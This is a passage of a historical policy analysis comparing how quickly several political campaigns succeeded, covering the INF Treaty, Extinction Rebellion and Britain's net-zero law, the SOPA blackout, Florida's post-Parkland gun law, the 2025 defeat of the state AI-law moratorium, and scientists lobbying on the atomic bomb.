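European protests mattered more than the American freeze campaign to the origins of the INF Treaty. The treaty's central bargain goes back to the "zero option" of November 1981, in which Reagan offered to cancel new American missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union removed its own. The administration was worried about demonstrations in Europe and made the offer to calm them. It had barely noticed the campaign at home. Richard Burt of the State Department joked to a British campaigner that "we got the idea from your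 banners". Thomas Graham, an arms control official, said the offer was meant to be refused so that deployment could go ahead, although others in the administration denied this. When Gorbachev agreed in 1987 to negotiate over these missiles separately from SDI, Shultz thought going back on the offer would be "political dynamite".

Supporters of "peace through strength" can point to the same treaty. President George H. W. Bush used that phrase in 1992, when he claimed that his side had ignored "the nuclear freeze crowd". NATO began deploying its missiles in late 1983 despite the protests, which gave Gorbachev a reason to trade away his own in return for their removal. If the demonstrators had stopped the deployment, the United States would have had less to trade. Wittner answers that Gorbachev and two of his senior advisers denied being intimidated by American power. Their denials are weak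 evidence, because few leaders would admit to being intimidated.

Wittner has better evidence that Western activists influenced Gorbachev. In February 1987 Gorbachev privately told the Politburo that separating the missiles from SDI would be "our response to the state of public opinion around the world". This suggests that Western public pressure eventually influenced the Soviet government, but only after a change of leader that American campaigners could not have brought about. Without Gorbachev, the campaign would probably have led only to softer rhetoric, fewer MX missiles and stalled talks.

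Quiet persuasion probably could not have done better in 1981, because supporters of arms control had few officials left to persuade. By that November, the administration included 32 members of the Committee on the Present Danger, a hawkish group that had led the opposition to President Carter's arms control efforts. Reagan was one of them. Roger Molander, an expert who supported arms control, had worked on the staff of the National Security Council under three presidents. In 1980 he founded Ground Zero, an organisation that taught the public about nuclear war, and in April 1982 it held events in 650 communities.

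## Extinction Rebellion and Britain's net-zero law, 2018 to 2019

Extinction Rebellion (XR), a British group that uses mass civil disobedience to demand action on climate change, seems to have won a national law within eight months of its launch, whereas the freeze campaign never got the agreement it asked for. On 31 October 2018, XR brought more than 1,000 people to block Parliament Square in London, where police arrested 15 of them (Common Dreams, 2018). By the end of June 2019, the law required Britain to reach net-zero emissions by 2050, which means removing as much greenhouse gas from the atmosphere as it still emits. If the protests produced that law, premise 2 is badly wrong.

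The table includes what happened before the launch as well as after it.

| Event | Date | Time from XR's launch |
|---|---|---|
| Climate Change Act | 2008 | 10 years before |
| UN science report on 1.5°C of warming | 8 October 2018 | 23 days before |
| Minister asks for advice on net zero | 15 October 2018 | 16 days before |
| London occupations begin | 15 April 2019 | 5½ months after |
| Commons declares a climate emergency | 1 May 2019 | 6 months after |
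| Official advisers recommend net zero by 2050 | May 2019 | About 6 months after |
| Commons debates the new target | 24 June 2019 | Just under 8 months after |

The April protests were on a scale that no environmental group had tried in a Western capital. *Large-Scale Disruptive Activism Strengthened Environmental Attitudes in the United Kingdom* (Kenward and Brick, 2024) reports that protesters blocked five central road junctions for ten days and police made more than 1,000 arrests. Organisers claimed tens of thousands of participants. Six days after the occupations ended, the House of Commons declared an environment and climate emergency, language XR had used since its launch. The declaration had no legal force. In June, Prime Minister Theresa May announced the net-zero target, and Parliament approved it that month.

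### The request that came before the protests

The Climate Change Act of 2008 already committed Britain to cutting its emissions to 80 per cent below their 1990 level by 2050. It also set up an independent expert body, the Committee on Climate Change, and allowed ministers to tighten the target by order after taking the committee's advice. An order is secondary legislation, which Parliament can approve or reject but normally can't amend. The debate is short, so a government can change the law in weeks.

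The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, published its report on 1.5°C of warming on 8 October 2018. A week later the energy minister, Claire Perry, asked the committee in a letter for advice on a date for net zero, according to the government's press release, *Climate experts asked for advice on net zero target*. She also asked whether it was the right time to put such a target into law (Evans, 2018, *Government asks when UK should hit net-zero emissions*). Business groups, including Prince Charles's Corporate Leaders Group, were already calling on governments to aim for net zero by 2050, according to Zemo Partnership's *Energy Minister asks CCC whether UK should have 'net zero' CO2 target* (2018).

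XR's public campaign therefore can't have prompted the request. It could still have affected how ministers responded to the committee's advice, which divided the cabinet. The committee advised that reaching net zero would take investment of 1 to 2 per cent of GDP a year, the same share that Parliament had expected the weaker 80 per cent target to need. Philip Hammond, the chancellor, was more worried about the cost. Just before the announcement, the Financial Times obtained a leaked letter from him and reported a cost of more than £1 trillion. Carbon Brief's *The UK becomes first major economy to set net-zero climate goal* points out that this was the committee's estimate added up over three decades.

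May had several reasons to overrule him. She was about to leave office, and Rutter's *Net zero target should not be slipped through without proper debate* describes her as a prime minister in search of a legacy. The Independent reported that the committee wanted the target in law immediately, ahead of a UN summit in September. A WWF specialist told MPs that 135 businesses had written to May in support. James (2022), in *Climate Politics*, reports that the Conservative Environment Network, a group within her own party, strongly backed the change. The Climate Coalition, an alliance of mainstream groups, had delivered a petition with almost 750,000 names to Downing Street. The coalition notes that May's announcement mentioned the groups that had written to her.

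Rutter, who disliked the haste, credits XR's supporters with raising interest in climate change and pushing the "climate emergency" up the political agenda. XR's co-founder Gail Bradbrook claimed more when she gave evidence to MPs a week after the announcement. In the transcript, the Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee's *Clean Growth Strategy and International Climate Change Targets* (2019), she calls the target "a testament to the effectiveness of radical campaigning", thanks the school strikers, and then rejects the target as dishonest and half-baked. XR had demanded net zero by 2025 and a citizens' assembly, a panel of randomly chosen members of the public, to guide the policy. The target date was 2050, 25 years later than XR wanted and five years later than even WWF, a much more conventional group, had asked for. The climate assembly that Britain later held was only advisory.

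The school strikes make it even harder to assign credit for the law. They began in 2018 with the Swedish teenager Greta Thunberg, who spoke in support of XR at its launch, and their organisers say they drew more than 1.4 million children in 2019. When the Commons debated the target on 24 June, the Conservative MP Kemi Badenoch welcomed it and said that many of her constituents, "especially schoolchildren", would be delighted (DeSmog's *Kemi Badenoch Claims There Was ‘No Plan’ for Net Zero* (2025)). This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that MPs had noticed the children at least as much as XR's roadblocks.

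XR deserves credit for much of the attention and probably for the timing of the emergency declaration. It may also have made Hammond's objections harder to sustain, or brought the order forward by some weeks. But the target might well have become law in the same month without the protests, because the advice was due anyway and a departing prime minister wanted to act on it.

### What the April protests did to public opinion

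YouGov regularly asks Britons to pick the three most important issues facing the country. The share who included the environment rose from 17 per cent in mid-April 2019 to 27 per cent in early June, when only Brexit and health ranked higher. Barasi (2019), in *Polls reveal surge in concern in UK about climate change*, had earlier looked at how the public reacted to UN conferences, science reports, extreme weather and protests between 2006 and 2014, and found only one comparable jump, after the floods of the winter of 2013–14. The number of people worried about the environment then halved within two weeks. In 2019 concern was still high in late July, when Ipsos' *Concern about climate change reaches record levels with half now 'very concerned'* reported the highest level in 15 years, based on interviews with 1,007 adults.

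Concern had also been rising for a year and a half before the occupations. YouGov's figure was only 9 per cent at the end of 2017, and a government poll in March 2019 had already found more concern about climate change than any comparable poll since at least 2008. During the ten days of the protests, the BBC also showed a major David Attenborough documentary on climate change and Thunberg visited London, so national polls cannot separate the effect of the protests from the effects of the documentary and the visit.

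Kenward and Brick tried to isolate the effect of Extinction Rebellion's (XR) occupations on public opinion by combining a survey with an experiment. They surveyed a nationally representative panel of 832 people, of whom 540 answered again during the occupations and 442 some weeks afterwards. The share who had heard of XR rose from 9 to 50 per cent. Environmental concern rose by 0.06 standard deviations by the second survey and by 0.16 by the third, both less than the 0.2 that researchers conventionally call small. On average, dissatisfaction with the government's climate policy and support for disruptive protest did not change detectably, although opinions about the protests became more polarised.

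In the experiment, 1,441 other people saw either a BBC report on the first day of the protests, a Daily Mail article about it, a video made by XR, or an unrelated clip about Shakespeare's house. XR's video raised support for the disruption by about 0.6 standard deviations, a medium-to-large effect, but raised people's intention to act themselves by only 0.1. The BBC report had a small positive effect on support for the disruption, and the Daily Mail article had none. None of the three raised environmental concern.

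That last result weakens the case that XR raised concern. In the panel, too, people who learned about the group during the protests did not become more concerned than those who didn't. Kenward and Brick still think the protests probably caused part of the national rise, because YouGov's figure jumped at exactly that time and not around a school strike. But the Attenborough documentary fits the timing just as well. XR paid for the study, and Kenward took part in the protests, though he and Brick registered most of their hypotheses and methods before analysing the data.

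YouGov probably found a ten-point jump where the panel found only a tiny change because their questions differed. The panel measured how worried people were, and many were worried already. YouGov asked people to rank the environment against other issues. The events of April seem to have made climate change a higher priority for people without changing many minds about it, much as the freeze campaign drew on an existing majority.

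Kountouris and Williams also found mixed effects in *Do protests influence environmental attitudes?* (2022). A large household survey happened to be under way at the time, so they compared people who answered before the protests with people who answered after them. Those who answered later were less likely to oppose environmental policies, but also less willing to pay extra for environmentally friendly goods. The two groups did not differ in their views on how serious or how close the crisis was.

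Social Change Lab has been more enthusiastic, though with caveats. In *Initial research on social movements & protest*, the group's early summary of its work, Ozden and Glover (2022) observe that XR's protests coincided with the rise in concern but accept that this does not establish a cause. Their preliminary estimate is that XR prevented 16 tons of greenhouse gas emissions for every pound it spent, which would make it twelve times as cost-effective as the climate charity that effective altruists then rated highest. They call the estimate far from conclusive, and it can hardly be more certain than estimates of how much of Britain's climate policy XR caused. Ozden had previously worked on XR's strategy. Social Change Lab later commissioned three surveys of about 2,000 people each, which found no loss of support despite disruptive protests. The surveys covered the protests of April 2022, so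 they can't settle what happened in 2019.

Public support for drastic action was also weaker than it appeared. During the occupations, a Sky Data poll found that 60 per cent approved of XR's 2025 target. In another Sky poll, only 28 per cent said they would significantly cut their driving, and the same share said they would significantly cut their flying. Because a distant target requires very little of anyone when it passes, it suited a movement that wanted quick results, but it was a poor test of what voters would accept later.

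### Seven years of the target

XR lost momentum within the year. The April protests seem to have led people to form more local groups, but in the autumn, activists carried out an action at Canning Town in east London that mainly affected poorer and ethnic-minority Londoners. Kenward and Brick think it probably damaged XR's popularity, and growth tailed off afterwards. In 2023 XR pledged to disrupt only the government, not the general public.

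By then Parliament had made XR's 2019 tactics riskier to repeat in Britain, partly because XR and the groups that followed it had been so disruptive. The Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022 widened the police's powers to restrict protests. The Public Order Act 2023 made it an offence for protesters to cause serious disruption by attaching themselves to people, objects or buildings.

Enforcement of the target has been patchy. When Parliament approved it, Britain was already off course for two of the five-year emissions limits, called carbon budgets, set under the old, weaker target. In 2022 the government's advisers still found "major failures in delivery". The 2019 order also left out international aviation and shipping, and Extinction Rebellion complained that October that ministers had just refused to include them.

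The target still stands, but the parties no longer agree on it. In March 2025 Badenoch, by then the Conservative leader, disowned the 2050 date that her party had put into law and said that Britain could not meet it without bankrupting itself (Evans, 2025, *Why Conservative leader Kemi Badenoch is wrong about UK's net-zero goal*). That October she promised to repeal the whole 2008 Act if the Conservatives won a majority (Ward, 2025, *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*). Reform UK, a party to the right of the Conservatives, also promises to reverse Labour's net-zero policies.

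The Labour government still supports the net-zero target and has the votes to protect it. In June 2026 the Commons comfortably approved the next carbon budget, which sets an emissions target for 2040. Labour, the Liberal Democrats and the Greens voted for it, and the Conservatives and Reform voted against (Holder, 2026, *'A decisive moment'*). A Conservative MP, Andrew Bowie, had a motion to repeal the 2008 Act listed for 2 September. According to the Liberal Democrat MP Heylings in *The Conservatives have traded conservation for a scorched earth policy*, his party dropped it the night before, possibly only because he had just joined the shadow cabinet. The net-zero target will probably last until the next election, and its survival after that depends on who wins.

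Some of this weakness may come from how the target became law. Rutter complained at the time that the government was making its biggest economic decision with minimal discussion, and Badenoch now says there was never a plan. A longer debate in 2019 might have committed more Conservatives to the policy, but it might also have given Hammond's side time to stop it.

### The decade that made eight months possible

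The 2008 Act, which allowed May to move so fast, came partly from an earlier public campaign, Friends of the Earth's "Big Ask", which called for a climate law. After the Conservatives lost the 2005 election, their new leader, David Cameron, took up the campaign to improve the party's image. Rutter told Carbon Brief that Cameron's enthusiasm allowed the environment secretary, David Miliband, to persuade a sceptical Gordon Brown at the Treasury to accept legally binding targets. Public campaigning, competition between the parties and persuasion inside the government all contributed to the Act, which came about three years after that election.

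When XR launched ten years later, Britain already had a statutory target, a respected committee to advise on it and a government that had just asked whether to tighten it. The net-zero law took about fourteen years counting from the 2005 election, or thirty counting from Margaret Thatcher's 1989 speech on climate change at the UN.

The earlier work that produced the 2008 Climate Change Act mattered most in Theresa May's last weeks as prime minister. She announced the net-zero target in June 2019 and left office in July. Without the Act, she would have needed a new bill, which would have had to go through committee and amendments in both Houses when Brexit had nearly paralysed Parliament. Such a bill would probably not have passed before she left, however large the protests were.

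## Three campaigns that won within weeks

Britain set its net-zero target eight months after Extinction Rebellion launched, but ministers had asked for advice on the target before the launch. Three American campaigns won faster, and there is a stronger case that they caused their results. Internet users and technology companies stopped two online piracy bills in 2012. Survivors and bereaved parents helped win a gun law in Florida in 2018. In 2025 a coalition led by conservatives stopped Congress from suspending state AI laws.

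| Campaign | Start of the count | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the piracy bills | First online protest, 16 November 2011 | Congress shelves both bills, 20 January 2012 | 65 days |
| For a Florida gun law | School shooting, 14 February 2018 | Governor signs the law, 9 March 2018 | 23 days |
| Against the AI moratorium | Congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene objects, 3 June 2025 | Senate removes it, 1 July 2025 | 28 days |

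The 2012 and 2025 campaigns were blocking campaigns, which try to stop a proposed measure. Only the Florida campaign needed legislators to pass a new law.

### The website blackout of January 2012

The Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) and the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA) targeted foreign websites that distributed pirated films, music and goods. The bills would have let courts order advertising networks and payment companies to stop dealing with such sites, and internet providers to block them. Senator Patrick Leahy introduced PIPA in May 2011, and Representative Lamar Smith introduced SOPA on 26 October. The film and music industries supported both bills. Opponents feared the bills would shut down sites that publish what their users upload, such as YouTube.

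The protests began on 16 November, when Tumblr, Mozilla and other companies put black banners on their sites during the first House hearing on SOPA. On 15 December a House committee started amending the bill and voted down several changes that would have met the critics' concerns. A week later Reddit users proposed a boycott of GoDaddy, a company that registers web addresses and had backed SOPA. GoDaddy dropped its support the next day. On 11 January Leahy offered to have the website-blocking provisions studied before they took effect, and the White House soon said it would not support a law that restricted free expression.

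On 18 January Wikipedia's volunteer editors, who had voted about nine to one for the protest, closed the English-language site for 24 hours. Fight for the Future, the advocacy group that coordinated the blackout, counted more than 115,000 participating websites. About 8 million people used Wikipedia's protest page to look up their members of Congress, and 3 million emailed Congress. Senator Ron Wyden, a leading opponent of the bills, said lawmakers had collected more than 14 million names. These totals overlap and come mainly from the bills' opponents, but even a tenth would have been many complaints for one day. Time magazine counted ten senators who switched to opposing the bills, and nearly twice as many House members. Congressional leaders shelved both bills on 20 January, and Congress never passed either.

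Large technology companies gave the campaign much of its reach. Google covered its logo with a black bar linking to a petition that collected over 4.5 million signatures. The nuclear freeze campaign had delivered about half as many to the superpowers' UN missions after two years, although signing online took far less effort. Mark Zuckerberg urged his social media followers to contact Congress. Chris Dodd, who ran the film industry's trade association, called the blackout an abuse of the companies' power.

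Dodd had a point that this was unusual. The campaigners did not have to build an audience, because the websites already had one, and the companies had lobbyists and a commercial reason to oppose the bills. The companies might have weakened the bills without public help, since Leahy was already retreating a week before the blackout. But so many legislators changed sides on the day of the blackout that the volume of complaints probably ensured the bills' defeat.

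The tactic also depended on legislators fearing their voters. In July 2012 the editors of the Russian-language Wikipedia closed their site for a day to protest a bill restricting the internet, but the Russian parliament passed it the next day.

### Florida's gun law after Parkland

On 14 February 2018 a 19-year-old with a semi-automatic rifle killed 17 people at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland, Florida. Surviving students founded a gun-control group, Never Again MSD, and one of them, X González, gave a speech, widely shared online, attacking politicians funded by the gun lobby. Ryan Petty and Andrew Pollack, who had each lost a daughter, lobbied for a school safety bill. The public protest and the parents' lobbying began at almost the same time, so nobody can fully separate their effects.

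Governor Rick Scott signed the bill on 9 March, 23 days after the shooting. It raised the minimum age for buying a gun from 18 to 21 and banned bump stocks, which let a semi-automatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. It also created a "red flag" procedure that lets a court temporarily remove guns from someone it considers dangerous. The age limit would have stopped the Parkland gunman from buying his rifle legally, but people aged 21 and over could still buy the same model.

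The bill also allowed trained teachers to carry guns. Pollack favoured arming teachers and has endorsed politicians who oppose gun control, unlike many of the other parents and survivors. The provision on arming teachers probably explains why Democrats in the Florida House voted 31 to 10 against the bill. Republicans supported it by 57 to 19, so it would have lost by 60 to 57 if those ten Democrats had also voted no. In the state Senate, it passed by 20 to 18, and one changed vote would have produced a tie. With votes this close, a bill that gave the students more might well have lost.

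In Washington, the same shooting and protests had much less effect. Petty worked with senators on two narrower bills, about school security and the records used in background checks. Congress did not pass a broader law, the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act, until June 2022, more than four years after Parkland and a month after a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas. The Act added checks on gun buyers under 21 but did not change the federal minimum age for buying a gun.

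The difference in voting rules explains part of the delay. Most bills in the U.S. Senate need 60 of 100 votes to end debate, and the 2022 Act got 65. Florida's bill had the support of 53 per cent of the state senators who voted, which would have been too few to end debate in the U.S. Senate.

### The campaign against the AI moratorium

The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a right-leaning think tank, proposed the idea in 2024, according to AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). House Republicans put it into President Trump's tax and spending bill, which passed the House in May 2025. Supporters said fifty sets of rules would hold American companies back in competing with China. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes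 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) reports that the moratorium was the top priority for Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies, so this time much of the industry lost.

Some Republicans objected in May, and counting from then would add two or three weeks to the 28 days in the table. But opposition picked up mainly after the House vote, because few people had noticed the provision. On 3 June the Republican congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene admitted that she had voted for the bill without knowing it contained the moratorium, and threatened to vote against the final version. Her party had an eight-vote majority in the House.

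A budget bill can pass the Senate by a simple majority, but its provisions have to concern spending or revenue. Senator Ted Cruz therefore tied the moratorium to federal broadband grants, offering $500 million for AI to states that complied. This gave advocacy groups another argument against it, and they warned that states with AI laws might lose their share of the whole $42 billion broadband fund (Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025)).

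During June, unions, faith groups and more than 100 consumer and child-safety groups joined the opposition, as did the Heritage Foundation, an influential conservative think tank. On 26 June NASCIO (2025), which represents the states' chief information officers, published a letter on behalf of states, cities and counties. The next day 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked congressional leaders to remove the provision, according to Axios' *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill* (2025). Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* also lists 40 state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states among the opponents.

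These groups had still not won by the last weekend of June. On Sunday 29 June, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the most outspoken Republican critic in the Senate, agreed on a compromise with Cruz. It cut the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on child safety and on the use of people's names, images and voices. But these laws were exempt only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Critics thought that phrase was vague and likely to cause lawsuits (Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine*, 2025). That night LawAI, a legal research group, published an analysis showing that the text might not protect the laws Blackburn cared about. Advocacy groups took the analysis to Senate leaders on Monday (Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*).

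Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* recounts the final day. At 8 a.m. on Monday, Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer, phoned Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, and asked for the first hour of his show, *War Room*. They spent the day telling the audience to call their senators. Bannon phoned Blackburn to promise his audience's support if she abandoned the deal, and Davis urged Trump's staff to keep the president quiet. At about 6 p.m. Bannon announced that Blackburn had changed her mind, and she confirmed it two hours later. By 9 p.m. she and the Democrat Maria Cantwell had filed an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate passed the amendment 99 to 1 at around 4:30 the next morning.

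That margin exaggerates the strength of the opposition. If all 47 Democrats and their allies voted for removal, the amendment needed four Republicans. Josh Hawley and Rand Paul already opposed the moratorium, Blackburn brought the total to 50, and Susan Collins then brought it to 51. *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* quotes the AI policy analyst Neil Chilson, who calls the real result "a really close win" and says Republican leaders staged a near-unanimous vote to reunite the party once they knew they would lose. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reports that Cruz, who voted against his own provision, said the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to it.

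Republican staff members and technology lobbyists told Nguyen that Bannon and Davis deserved all the credit. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, also endorsed the two men's account. Blackburn's office disputed that Bannon had persuaded her, and she told reporters that the language of the compromise had problems. She may have been responding to LawAI's analysis as much as to the phone calls. Weeks of opposition from governors and children's groups also gave her good reasons to return to her earlier position.

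The public part of the final push was small. Davis said 3,000 people made 9,000 contacts with senators' offices, or roughly 170 for each Republican senator. The 2012 blackout had produced over three hundred times as many emails. A few thousand callers may have been enough because they came from the senators' own party, on a day when one or two votes decided the outcome. The campaign also involved a good deal of elite persuasion, including a legal memo, governors' letters and private calls to the White House.

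### Did it matter that the opposition looked unprompted?

Leicht uses the moratorium's defeat as evidence against building an AI safety movement. In his account, senators struck it out because they were convinced it faced genuine grassroots opposition, and its supporters had no good reply. He argues that if AI safety funders had spent the previous months building a movement on the populist right, the supporters could have dismissed the same opposition as manufactured.

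But much of the opposition was openly organised. Bannon and Davis told their audience on air to call the Senate. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safeguards, published a letter from state lawmakers on 3 June. Encode, a youth advocacy group that Leicht recommends as a model, published a coalition letter against the revised version. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, announced that more than 60,000 Americans had urged the Senate to let states enforce AI safety laws. Senators' offices receive organised calls every week and would very likely have recognised that this opposition was organised too.

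Cruz also tried the reply that Leicht thinks was unavailable, complaining that "outside interests" had opposed the deal. His list of people who hated the moratorium included China, California's Democratic governor and the leader of a teachers' union. That argument was unlikely to persuade Republican senators who had just received a letter from 17 governors of their own party. The senators seem to have cared more about who was objecting than about whether someone had asked the objectors to speak up.

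Leicht's narrower point, that the opposition benefited from having no visible link to AI safety funders, is more plausible. According to *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, hardly anyone in the debate mentioned catastrophic risk. The vocal opponents talked about children, copyright, privacy and bias against conservatives. Leicht says that PauseAI escaped notice only because its contribution was so much smaller than Bannon's. AI safety groups took part, but others led the campaign. No prominent AI safety movement has led a comparable fight, so Leicht's prediction of what would happen if one did is untested.

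Some of the likely causes were unrelated to appearances. The wording of the compromise was open to attack no matter who criticized it. Trump also did not publicly endorse the deal, although Cruz said the president had privately called it "terrific" and lobbyists expected an endorsement at 1 a.m. Without one, Republican senators had little protection from their own voters.

### Preemption after the vote

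Trump signed the budget bill on 4 July 2025 without the moratorium, but its supporters kept trying other routes.

| Date | Attempt to limit state AI laws | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| November–December 2025 | Provision in the annual defence bill | Republicans dropped it |
| 11 December 2025 | Executive order | In force, but cannot itself override state law |
| March 2026 | Provision in a package of children's online safety bills | Not law |
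| June 2026 | Draft bill with a three-year freeze on some state laws | Its Democratic co-author is rewriting her proposals |
| July 2026 | Proposed Federal Trade Commission statement | Still a proposal |

Trump asked Congress in November to put a single federal AI standard in the defence bill or pass it separately. Sanders and two other Republican governors, Spencer Cox of Utah and Ron DeSantis of Florida, were among those who objected (Justin, *Republican Governors Criticize Trump Push to Ban State AI Rules*). In early December the House Republican leader, Steve Scalise, said the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for the standard (Broadband Breakfast, *Scalise*, 2025).

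Nine days later, just over five months after the Senate vote, Trump signed an executive order with a similar aim. It created a task force in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some of their broadband funding. But only Congress can preempt state law, as Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump's national AI standard* (2026) points out, so the order depends on the courts and on states' fear of losing funds. By May several parts had stalled, including the Commerce Department's review of which state laws to challenge (National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*).

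State laws can still be weakened without a federal statute. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026 after the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over it, but before any court had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) does not say how much the lawsuits influenced the change, but Colorado's experience suggests that the Senate vote protected states less than it seemed to at the time.

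The proposals in Congress have also become less one-sided. Thierer told Roll Call that the main objection to the moratorium was that "you can't preempt something with nothing". In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft that would place a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI systems. States could still regulate how people use them. In exchange, the largest developers would have to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026)). The ten-year moratorium had included no such duties. Its defeat probably forced supporters of preemption to offer more, although later fears about powerful models must have contributed too.

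Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterms, and the new Congress is due to meet in January. Trahan has been reworking the FRONTIER Act, another bill she wrote with Obernolte, to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). At a debate on 1 December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, still objected to the three-year freeze, saying "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Seventeen months after the July 2025 vote, Congress has passed no general preemption of state AI laws, but opponents have had to fight each new attempt.

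### Stopping a measure and making one

Campaigns to block something have a structural advantage in American politics. A bill has to get through committees, two chambers and usually a president, and its opponents need to stop it at only one of those points. If they succeed, the existing law stays in place and nobody has to enforce anything new. Opponents of a proposed data centre have the same advantage when a local council has to approve it.

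Opponents can also win without agreeing with one another. Bannon and the Senate's Democrats could not have written an AI law together, but they could help defeat the same provision for different reasons. Amba Kak says in AI Now Institute's *Why the AI Moratorium’s Defeat May Signal a New Political Era* that it is easier to agree on what people don't want than to say what they do want. *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* concludes that opponents of a bad bill can use any honest objection that wins votes, even one that is not their main concern, whereas people promoting a good bill have to explain what it is really for.

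The groups behind the SOPA blackout ran into this difficulty two years later. In February 2014 Fight for the Future, Google, Reddit, Mozilla and others organised another online protest, mainly to get Congress to pass a bill limiting government surveillance. More than 6,000 websites took part, about a twentieth of the 2012 number, and the campaign reported about 90,000 calls and 188,000 emails to Congress. Congress did not pass a version of the bill until June 2015, sixteen months later, even though the organisers had a tested method and many of the same allies. The comparison is imperfect because the 2014 protest was much smaller.

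Florida is the counterexample, because its legislators made a new rule in 23 days, faster than either blocking campaign won. Republicans controlled both chambers and the governor's office, so the bill did not need a deal between the two parties' leaders, although it did need some Democratic votes. Officials could also put the measures into effect without inventing a new system of regulation, since gun dealers already had a minimum age to check. And the bill left out the most contested demand, a ban on the kind of rifle the gunman had used, while giving supporters of armed teachers something they wanted.

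## Scientists and the atomic bomb, 1939 to 1946

Between 1939 and 1946 American scientists tried three times to change their government's policy on the atomic bomb. They first asked President Franklin Roosevelt to support research that might lead to one. In 1945 some of them asked the government not to use it on Japan without warning, and after the war many campaigned against military control of atomic energy. The physicist Leo Szilard took part in all three. Since many of the same people lobbied the same government each time, the case is a good test of premise 3, that elite persuasion takes months.

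| What the scientists wanted | Start of the count | Time to reach officials | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bomb programme | Einstein's letter, August 1939 | About 10 weeks | Tentative approval, January 1942 (2 years 5 months) |
| No surprise attack on Japan | Franck Report, 11 June 1945 | 1 day | Rejection, 21 June 1945 (10 days) |
| Civilian control of atomic energy | Army-backed bill, 3 October 1945 | A few weeks | Act signed, 1 August 1946 (10 months) |

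### Persuading Roosevelt to start

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin discovered that uranium atoms could split, and physicists soon worked out that this released enormous energy. Szilard and other refugees feared that Hitler would get a bomb first. In August 1939 Szilard helped Albert Einstein write to Roosevelt that "extremely powerful bombs" were conceivable and that the United States should support the research. Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of the president, delivered the letter on 11 October.

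Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, attributes the delay to Roosevelt's preoccupation with Europe, where war had broken out in September. The Library of Congress (2020) says Sachs held on to the letter until he could present it in person, because he worried the president would overlook it. Both explanations may be right, since it is hard to get a meeting with a president who is preoccupied with a war.

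Roosevelt moved quickly once Sachs got his meeting. He worried about the cost at first but agreed over breakfast the next morning, and his new Advisory Committee on Uranium met on 21 October. By 1 November it had recommended buying four tons of graphite and fifty tons of uranium oxide for experiments. Yet the government spent nothing until February 1940, when it spent only $6,000. Private foundations paid for most of the research in 1939 and 1940.

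The Nuclear Museum in the United States considers the letter vital to the bomb project. The letter brought the research under an official body, but two years later that work had not led to a decision to build anything.

The science administrator Vannevar Bush succeeded much faster in June 1940, when he asked Roosevelt to set up a national committee for defence research. Gosling says Roosevelt agreed in less than ten minutes. But Bush had been preparing since shortly after the war began. He had consulted other science administrators, cleared the plan with the armed forces and won over Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's closest adviser. France was also about to fall. As with Britain's net-zero law, approval came quickly because people had already spent a long time preparing for it.

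Bush's committee took over the uranium research, but he still wanted evidence that a bomb could matter in the coming war. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences, led by the physicist Arthur Compton, disappointed him in May 1941 by reporting that no bomb would be ready before 1945. In July he received a draft report from the MAUD Committee, a British group studying the same problem. The British had specific plans for a uranium bomb and thought it could be ready in about two years.

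Compton's panel was right about the date. The British were about two years too optimistic, and they dismissed plutonium, which the Americans used in the first bomb they tested. Even so, the MAUD report did more to change policy, because it gave Bush a concrete plan from scientists he and Roosevelt respected.

The British findings also needed someone to promote them in person. Mark Oliphant, a physicist from Birmingham, toured the United States and discovered that the uranium committee's chairman, Lyman Briggs, had not told its members about them. Oliphant then went to see Bush and the physicist Ernest Lawrence, who was already pressing for faster work. The Nuclear Museum's *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* calls Oliphant's lobbying the "catalyst" that finally got the American effort going.

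On 9 October 1941, almost exactly two years after Sachs's visit, Roosevelt told Bush to move as fast as possible, but only on research and development. In November, Bush sent him a more encouraging report by Compton, which put the cost of separating enough uranium at $50 million to $100 million. Roosevelt returned it on 19 January 1942 with a handwritten "OK", which the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb* treats as the tentative go-ahead. Later that year, the Army set up the Manhattan Engineer District, the organisation that built the bomb.

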